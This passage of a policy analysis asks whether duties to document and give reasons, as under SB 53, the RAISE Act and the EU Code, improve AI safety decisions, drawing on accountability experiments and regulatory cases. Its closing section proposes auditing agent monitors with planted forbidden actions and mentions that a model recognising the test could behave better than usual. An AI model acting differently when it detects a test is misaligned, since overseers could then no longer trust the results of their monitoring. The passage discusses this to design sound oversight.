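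This experiment's large sample and random assignment make it the best evidence here on process and outcomes. But the forecasters got clear answers to more than a hundred questions, and a company gets no such feedback on catastrophes. If its models had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90).

Some smaller predictions can be checked against what happens. For example, the invented company could state a 70% chance that outside users will raise its model's hacking score by fewer than 10 points within six months. If the AI Office scored such predictions, along with the capability forecasts that the EU Code already requires, it would add some outcome accountability to a system that relies mostly on process accountability.

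Companies would have an incentive to manipulate the scores. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that intelligence agencies could raise their accuracy by making more easy predictions. They cite division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who could earn bonuses only if profits rose each year. The managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services so that profits would grow steadily, at a cost to the company. The AI Office would therefore have to choose at least some of the questions itself.

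Tetlock and Mellers also point out that accountability may change which mistakes people make without reducing the total. If analysts fear blame for missing a weapons program, they can report more countries as suspects without getting better at identifying the real ones. A developer that fears blame for a disaster could similarly call more of its models dangerous. This might be a good change if the safeguards impose little burden, but it would not mean the developer's tests had improved.

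Results for other tasks are less encouraging than those of the forecasting tournament. Welton Chang's dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), reports that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse. Decisions about AI risk can be both highly random and politically charged.

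A published meta-analysis, statistically combining the results of many experiments, could show which conditions matter most. Patil and colleagues reported in 2014 that one was under way, and Chang and colleagues cited one in 2017 as still in preparation.

### Judges who write their reasons first

Legal decisions are a closer comparison than forecasts because judges have to apply written rules and justify the result. In *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, Liu (2016) tested whether writing reasons before deciding makes Chinese judges less biased.

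In the main experiment, 145 judges considered the case of a woman who was robbed, chased the robbers in her car, hit their motorcycle and killed one of them. The judges had to choose between lawful self-defense and manslaughter. Half of them also read that the woman was a government official and that the stolen money came from a bribe. A separate trial would deal with the bribe, so it should not have affected this decision.

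Liu let some judges decide immediately, had others write their reasons first, and made the rest wait one minute.

| Procedure | Average sentence without the bribe | Average sentence with the bribe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide immediately | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years |
| Wait one minute first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years |

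Writing reasons first reduced the effect of the bribe by about three quarters, but judges still gave weight to facts that should count. In a second case, about a theft, the defendant's earlier conviction legally called for a longer sentence, and judges added about a year for it whether or not they wrote their reasons first.

The evidence is thin. With only about two dozen judges in each group, the reduction had only marginal statistical significance. The one-minute wait also worked about as well as writing reasons, so the judges may just have needed time to think. Company executives usually have weeks before a release, so they may gain less from writing reasons.

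In another experiment, Liu had 81 judges decide how much a poor man should pay after he hit someone while rushing his pregnant wife to the hospital. The law required full compensation. Of the judges who wrote their reasons first, 65% ordered it, compared with 32% of those who gave the verdict first. In research by Ori Katz, judges who gave written justifications also kept closer to formal legal rules and relied less on their sense of fairness, according to Bar-Ilan University's *judicial decision making*.

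This effect is welcome if the rule is good. At the invented company, though, it might lead an executive to apply the 60% threshold exactly as written and dismiss a tester's well-founded feeling that the 52% result understates what the model can do.

Liu told some judges that students at Peking University would discuss their decisions, and this publicity made no detectable difference to what they decided. However, he also told them that they would remain anonymous, so the result may not apply to a company that publishes a transparency report under its own name.

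Who writes the reasons also matters. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), the published version of the work on bias, adds an experiment in which judges delegated the writing, as some judges do with their clerks, and this reinforced their biases. If an AI company's executives approve a release and its policy staff then write the justification, the executives may lose any benefit of writing it themselves.

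*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) reports that judges at a court in Shenzhen, China, make an initial decision, have a language model generate reasons for it, and then revise the text. AI developers could easily produce their safety reports the same way, and the reports would look as well reasoned as ones the decision-makers had written themselves.

Judges' written reasons can also hide what influenced them. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) reports further experiments with Chinese judges, which found that they may use a range of legal techniques to justify a biased result. Liu describes an earlier study by Holger Spamann and colleagues in which a defendant's lack of sympathy for his victim affected judges' verdicts, although it was legally irrelevant. The judges wrote their opinions after reaching a verdict, and discussed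 precedent and policy without mentioning the defendant's attitude.

*Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a chapter reviewing such research, argues that only fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges, plausibly apply to courts, because ordinary people behave very differently from judges on legal tasks. By that standard, Liu was right to recruit judges, but having them read short cases in a classroom was less realistic. The standard is also a reason for caution in applying any of these results to AI company executives.

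### Choices that get worse with reasons

Giving reasons before making a decision can also make the decision worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 college students to rate strawberry jams. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated choice. The researchers compared the students' ratings with those of trained experts.

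The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports the results as correlations with the experts, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.55 for students who did not analyze their preferences and 0.11 for those who gave reasons. Those who gave reasons may have relied on features that were easy to describe, such as chunkiness, and neglected others that had shaped their first reaction. Wilson and Schooler also tested 243 students on their choice of college courses.

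The jam experiment is weak evidence for trusting instinct. The sample was small, and most students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so some may have forgotten the earlier ones. They may also have adjusted their ratings to match the reasons they had just written. A related theory held that people make complex choices better while distracted, but a later experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage.

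The same mechanism could operate in a safety team, although a safety decision, unlike taste in jam, should rest on evidence that others can examine. A benchmark score is easy to cite, but an experienced tester may find it hard to say why a model's behavior seems wrong. If the report includes only reasons that the team can document, the score may get too much weight. A company could reduce this risk by letting testers record a concern without having to prove it.

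Extra information can also distract people who expect to have to justify their decisions. Tetlock and Mellers cite an experiment in which accountability made people respond more to details with little predictive value. A 300-page system card contains many such details, and its writers may feel obliged to discuss them all.

### Applying the conditions to the three AI regimes

The table compares these conditions with the two state laws and the EU Code. The comparison is an inference, because the experiments tested individuals on small tasks, not companies with launch dates, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake.

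| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duty applies | Results at release; reasons for changing the framework up to 30 days later | The same | Finding of acceptable risk before proceeding; written reasons by market release |
| Audience | Public and attorney general | Public, attorney general and the new state office | AI Office |
| Are its views known? | The public's are mixed; the attorney general cannot judge whether a release was wise | Not yet for the new office | Partly: the Code specifies the evidence but not how much risk is acceptable |
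| Process or outcome? | Process | Process | Mostly process, with a new assessment if evidence undermines the reasons |

The EU Code comes closest to the conditions under which having to give reasons encourages self-criticism. Under the Code, a company must judge the risk before it proceeds, and the company expects questions from officials who are supposed to understand the subject.

The state laws require so few reasons that the experiments are less relevant to them. A company can publish the 30-day justification after making the change, which matches the conditions under which people write defensively. New York's office could improve on this by requiring companies to explain a change before making it.

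Regulators face a conflict between encouraging companies to criticize their own decisions and giving them legal certainty. Companies want to know what the AI Office will accept, but once they know, they can write their justifications to please it. The public list of value judgments that Martino Lena proposed would limit this, because companies would know which choices they had to explain but not which answers the Office favored.

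Penalties may also make companies more defensive. Patil and colleagues note that small changes in wording can turn a friendly request for an explanation into a demand, though researchers have not fully studied the effects. A company that fears a fine, or a jury like those in Viscusi's mock trials, is more like Fox and Staw's insecure managers than like a student preparing for a conversation. Unlike a student, it can also pay a separate team to attack its reasoning.

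Studies of firms under similar laws examine decisions made under real commercial pressure, but they rarely assign the duty to give reasons at random. An AI developer could do this for its own minor decisions. Suppose its engineers request 400 new permissions for internal agents in a year. For a random half of the requests, the manager would have to write down reasons before deciding, and the rest would be decided as usual. Reviewers who did not know which decisions had required written reasons would then count the permissions that were wrongly granted. If requiring reasons cut the share of requests wrongly granted from 20% to 10%, an experiment of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

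## Results of similar duties in other industries

Governments have required factories, listed companies, aircraft makers, employers and social media platforms to document or explain how they manage a problem. Researchers could not assign these duties at random, so each study leaves some doubt about what the duty itself caused. But the organizations had money, contracts or reputations at stake, unlike the people in most psychology experiments.

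### Management-based regulation and symbolic compliance

Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan for a risk and document what it does, but lets the firm choose its own measures. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the idea in a 2003 article. A conventional pollution law might cap a factory's releases at 10,000 pounds a year or order it to install a particular filter. A management-based law would instead require the factory to study where its releases come from and write a plan for reducing them.

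Coglianese and Lazer thought management-based regulation worked best where firms differ too much for a single technical rule and regulators can't easily measure results. If regulators could easily measure results, they could just set a limit. Legislatures therefore have the most reason to choose this approach where it is hardest to find out whether it works.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend the approach for AI because AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed rules. They warn that without continuing oversight firms may "go through the motions" of planning, so they want regulators or other outsiders to audit the plans.

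The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar problem in employment. The US civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination but gave employers little guidance on how to avoid it. Many employers responded with written policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures because they show attention to the law whether or not they change who gets hired. Symbolic compliance means creating such structures, or producing the documents a law requires, without changing how the organization makes decisions.

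A symbolic structure can still do some good. An equal opportunity office may change hiring if it has a budget and a determined director, but the office's existence alone doesn't show outsiders whether it has either. Edelman and colleagues examined more than 1,000 federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Judges could likewise treat an AI developer's safety framework as evidence of safe practice without asking whether it works.

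Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) compared ways of promoting diversity at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Making particular people responsible for diversity led to the broadest gains for women and Black employees in management, while diversity training did little. This supports finding out who at an AI company must act on its safety framework, though employers that appointed someone may also have cared more about diversity to begin with.

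### Pollution plans in 14 states

By the 1990s, 14 US states required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. In Massachusetts, factories that use large amounts of listed chemicals must work out where they use them, identify ways to use less and estimate what each would cost. A state-certified planner must approve the plan, but the factory does not have to carry it out.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared about 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without laws requiring plants to plan how to prevent pollution. She used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants report their toxic releases each year. Releases fell by nearly 30% more at plants with this planning duty than at comparable plants elsewhere, but the effect lasted only about six years.

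The laws may have worked because planning showed managers how to save money. For example, a plant that finds a leaking valve can stop paying for the chemical it was losing. This could also explain why the effect faded. A plant can fix its leaking valves only once, and its next plan may contain only expensive changes. Or managers may have lost interest and begun copying the previous plan. Bennear's data on releases can't show which happened.

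The main reason to doubt causation is that states chose whether to pass these laws. A state whose voters had become more worried about pollution might have passed a planning law and also sent out more inspectors. Bennear compared changes over time, so permanent differences between states should not distort her result, but an inspection campaign that began at the same time as the law could.

The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that better monitoring by regulators could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Reporting thresholds can also make declines look larger than they are. If the threshold were 10,000 pounds a year, a plant could cut its use of a chemical from 10,500 pounds to 9,500 and stop reporting it, which would look like a fall to zero. In a later paper,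 Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts could come from plants that were no longer reporting.

Even so, this is the best evidence that a duty to plan can change what firms do. It covers thousands of plants, includes a comparison group and measures something close to the harm the laws were meant to reduce. Food safety, where researchers could also count the results, provides some support. Coglianese and Crum cite a study that found fewer foodborne illnesses after the US government required food producers to plan for hazards.

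### British companies that comply or explain

Since the 1990s, a company listed on the London Stock Exchange has had to follow a code of good governance or explain in its annual report why it does not. The code recommends, for example, that different people serve as chairman and chief executive. Of the five cases, this one depends most directly on written reasons.

For *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2005), Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud read the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. They checked each report for compliance with eight provisions, for a total of 10,288 checks. Companies complied in 85% of cases, and the rate rose from 77% at the start of the period to 91% at the end.

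Companies gave no explanation for 17% of their 1,576 departures from the code, although the code required one. The researchers counted an explanation as specific if it included checkable facts about the company, even if the argument was poor. In 1998, for example, the engineering company BBA gave a checkable explanation for having no senior independent director: three new directors had joined in the past year and the board needed time to settle. Reuters wrote a year later that it considered such an appointment "unnecessary at present", which any company could have written in any year.

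For a typical provision, about 90 of every 100 companies complied. Of the other ten, roughly two gave no explanation, six gave a general one and two gave a specific one.

Shareholders were supposed to judge these explanations, but the study suggests that few paid attention. Companies rarely improved a poor explanation and usually repeated it each year until they began to comply. Wm Morrison, a supermarket chain, did not comply with six of the eight provisions and gave poor explanations or none. Its shareholders apparently did not object until 2004, when it bought a rival and then issued the first profit warning in its history. The company had no non-executive directors before then, and appointed five within about a year.

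Arcot and colleagues also found that shares in companies that complied or gave specific explanations returned about 5% a year more than shares in companies that gave general explanations or none. The gap exceeded 12% after they adjusted for company size and valuation. They concluded that a poor explanation was a sign of a poorly run company and that investors had not noticed. But they did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, which could account for part of the gap.

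How much the code raised compliance is also uncertain, because there was no group of similar companies outside it, and the collapse of Enron in 2001 made boards everywhere more careful. The study suggests that the code had some effect, since compliance rose most on the two provisions that were new or stricter in 1998, from 35% to 80% for shorter executive contracts and from 57% to 92% for a senior independent director. However, most companies already met the older provisions, so compliance with those had less room to rise.

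Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) again reported frequent standard explanations and problems with enforcement and monitoring when they published the work in a journal. The regulator later shared some of this concern. Hinks (2015), in *More scrutiny on the way for ‘comply or explain’*, reported that the Financial Reporting Council planned to examine companies' explanations. Its chairman said that 94% of companies had met all of the code's provisions, or all but one or two, in 2014. The council's later guidance asks a company that departs from the code to describe its circumstances, give a convincing rationale, consider any risks, and say when it intends to comply.

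High compliance may be a sign that explanations don't work. *From principles to prosperity*, an opinion piece from the Institute of Directors, argues that comply or explain has passed its "sell-by date". Large index funds hold shares in thousands of companies and can't study each explanation, so a company that departs from any of the 41 provisions of the 2024 code risks criticism however good its reasons are. Complying is easier, even if the provision doesn't suit the company.

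An AI developer under SB 53 writes its own framework, whereas a British company has to follow a code that somebody else wrote. The AI developer can therefore avoid explaining itself by making the framework so loose that the developer never needs to depart from it.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refueling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. Military rules required a safety case for the Nimrod, the kind of structured argument that some researchers now propose for AI models. BAE Systems, which made the aircraft, had prepared most of it between 2001 and 2005 for a project team at the Ministry of Defence. Another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser.

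*The Nimrod Review*, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report for the government, concluded that the safety case had been the best chance to prevent the crash, because a careful one would have found the danger from the hot pipe. Instead, the people working on it assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after more than 30 years of flying, and the job became a paperwork exercise.

BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that the company did not disclose the scale of these gaps when it presented its work to the customer's project team in 2004. The team accepted the work, and so did QinetiQ, the outside adviser, whose staff had not read the reports properly. Neither the detailed document nor these approvals led anyone to deal with the pipe on the Nimrod.

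The aircraft's long record was weak evidence that it was safe, because a defect with a 1% chance each year of destroying an aircraft would probably not have done so in 30 years. AI developers have even less reason to rely on a clean record, because they replace their models every few weeks or months.

The Nimrod Review covered one crash, so it can't show how often safety cases fail. Nobody would have investigated this safety case so thoroughly if the aircraft had landed safely, and Haddon-Cave already knew which hazard to look for. Flaws in the aircraft's design caused the fire, and a better safety case could have revealed them but not fixed them. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, reviewed the literature on safety cases in 2011 and found that most papers gave opinions or explained how to write one, without testing whether safety cases work.

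Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would start by looking for danger instead of trying to prove safety. He wanted them to be short and easy to understand. He also thought the people who operate and maintain an aircraft should write its case themselves instead of leaving it to outside contractors. A 300-page system card would be too long by his standard, and an AI company that has its policy staff write the justification for a release would repeat the mistake of assigning the case to people who don't run the system.

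### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can use a biased tool as long as it publishes the audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

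For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers in late 2023. The students searched as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results, the researchers counted audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

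An employer that hasn't published an audit has not necessarily broken New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that relied on it more heavily would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and does not have to report its decision. Of the 26 employers that answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or was never covered by it.

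Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent. The researchers calculated that ignoring the law would cost at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while publishing a bad result could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination case. A common rule of thumb divides a group's selection rate by that of the most successful group and treats the group as possibly disadvantaged if the ratio is below 80%. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 80%, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market do worse. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

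The study began less than four months after the law took effect, and its sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they might have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. But later evidence is consistent with the study's findings. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year looking for every published audit and found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500.

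Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing data could hide bias in the audits that employers did publish. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The women's rate is 84% of the men's, which looks acceptable. But if another 20 women did not state their sex and the tool rejected them all, the true figure is 70% (42/120 divided by 50/100).

New York City did little to find violations of Local Law 144. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement, which covered July 2023 to June 2025 according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's enforcement agency examined 32 companies and found one potential violation, while the state's auditors found 17 among the same companies. Enforcement may now get tougher, because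 the agency has gained money, staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that the law led some employers to stop using AI hiring tools, even though nobody was enforcing it. Whether this made hiring fairer is unknown, because the law doesn't require anyone to audit the people who took over the screening.

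### Systemic risk reports from online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is the law most similar to the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their services every year for systemic risks, including risks to elections, children and public health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Digital Services Act lists the broad risks, but each platform decides how serious they are on its own service and what to do about them.

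A platform must also pay for a yearly independent audit. If the auditor recommends a change, the platform must make it or explain why it has not, much as a British company must explain a departure from the governance code. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that laws are often vague about what it means to audit an AI system. The European Commission tried to avoid that problem for platform audits by adopting detailed rules on how auditors should work.

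The public saw the first risk assessments in late 2024, more than a year after the platforms had written them. An initial analysis published by a coalition of civil society groups in March 2025 found that platforms wrote a lot about harmful posts by users and much less about how their own design choices, such as recommendation systems, could cause harm. The platforms described many safeguards but gave little data on whether these worked. For example, a reader could learn that a platform had a tool for limiting screen time, but not how many teenagers used it or whether they then spent less time on the app.

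The Commission has tested some of the assessments against other evidence. In July 2025 it preliminarily found that the shopping platform Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products. Temu had relied on general information about its industry instead of details about its own marketplace. The Commission's test purchases showed that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal goods, including baby toys and small electronics.

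In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok over features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. It thought TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features might harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spent on the app at night. TikTok rejected the finding. In both cases, officials could object to the assessment without deciding how much risk was acceptable, because they could look for something specific that the company should have considered.

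The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, against X, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. These failures were easier to prove than a weak risk assessment.

None of this shows whether the duty to assess risks has made platforms safer. The duty took effect for all the largest platforms at nearly the same time, so there is no comparison group. The platforms also hold most of the data needed to measure its effect, and they have changed their moderation policies for political and commercial reasons. The assessments do give the Commission specific claims to check, which it would otherwise have to get through investigations.

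### What differed between the cases

| Case | Who set the goal | Could outsiders measure the result? | Who read the documents | What usually followed a poor one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution plans | The factory | Yes, in pounds released, though factories reported their own figures | State officials and certified planners | The state could require a better plan |
| UK governance code | The authors of the code | Compliance yes, better management only indirectly | Shareholders | Nothing, unless the company also did badly |
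| Nimrod safety case | The Ministry of Defence | No, because crashes are rare | The project team and its adviser | They accepted it |
| New York City hiring audits | Nobody, since there was no pass mark | Partly, with much data missing | Applicants who could find them | Nothing in most cases |
| EU platform reports | The EU named the risks, and platforms set the targets | Rarely, because platforms hold the data | The Commission, auditors and later the public | Criticism, and sometimes an investigation |

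The pollution laws had the clearest success even though each factory set its own goal. This is mildly encouraging for SB 53, which also lets companies set their own. But the factories had other advantages, including changes that could pay for themselves and a public count of their releases. The five cases differ in too many ways to show which advantage mattered most.

AI developers have some financial reasons to reduce risk too. Better security protects a company's model weights from competitors as well as from terrorists, and customers prefer agents that don't delete their files. But a filter against biological weapons costs money to run, sometimes blocks legitimate scientists and saves the developer nothing unless it prevents a disaster. If the pollution laws worked mainly by showing companies where they could save money, documentation duties should improve security and reliability more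 than they reduce misuse.

In both the British and Nimrod cases, readers could have objected to poor reasons but didn't. Frontier AI has so few developers that a regulator could study every document closely, which an index fund with thousands of holdings can't do. But a small workload doesn't guarantee careful reading. The Nimrod project team had only one aircraft type to oversee and still didn't object. Readers also need a reason to look for bad news. The Ministry of Defence both operated the Nimrod and judged its safety case, whereas the AI Office doesn't sell the AI models it oversees.

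New York City's difficulty in telling which companies its law covers is less likely to recur with AI developers, because computing power and revenue are easier to establish than how heavily a manager relies on a score. New York State will also have a list of large developers, because it will require them to file a disclosure statement. But developers still have to judge whether an event is a critical safety incident, so an annual report from California that listed none would be as hard to interpret as a missing audit in New York City.

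### Measuring results when disasters are rare

Frontier AI most resembles the Nimrod in that the outcome people fear is too rare to count. Suppose the industry had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a new law cut this to 1%. That would be an enormous success, but the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would rise only from about 82% to 90%. Ten years without one would therefore barely help anyone tell whether the law had worked.

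Bennear could also compare plants in states with and without planning laws. Researchers have no such comparison for frontier developers, because the same few companies sell in California, New York and the EU and are unlikely to train a separate model with fewer precautions for Texas. Developers below the revenue threshold could be a comparison group, but their models are usually less capable, so the risks differ.

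Regulators could instead measure frequent events that probably contribute to a catastrophe. An outside team could plant 1,000 forbidden actions among the work of each developer's internal agents every year and count how many the monitors missed. Another could record how many hours skilled testers need to get past each developer's biological filters. A drop from 80 missed actions one year to 40 the next would be good evidence that a company's monitoring had improved, whatever the company had written in its framework.

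These figures would have some of the same weaknesses as the Toxics Release Inventory. A developer that knew the planted actions in advance could train its monitors to catch only those, so the testers would have to change the actions each year while keeping them equally hard to catch. A model that recognized the test might also behave better than usual. And a low rate of missed actions would not show that the missed ones were harmless, since a single theft of model weights could matter more than 100 trivial failures.

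Researchers would need to start before New York's law takes effect, to establish a baseline, and continue for years, because Bennear's result suggests that an early improvement may not last. If she had studied only the first three years after each law passed, she would have found a clear success and missed that the effect later faded. AI developers may also fix the easy problems in their first few frameworks and then copy the text forward, so an evaluation that found real progress in 2029 would need repeating in 2033.
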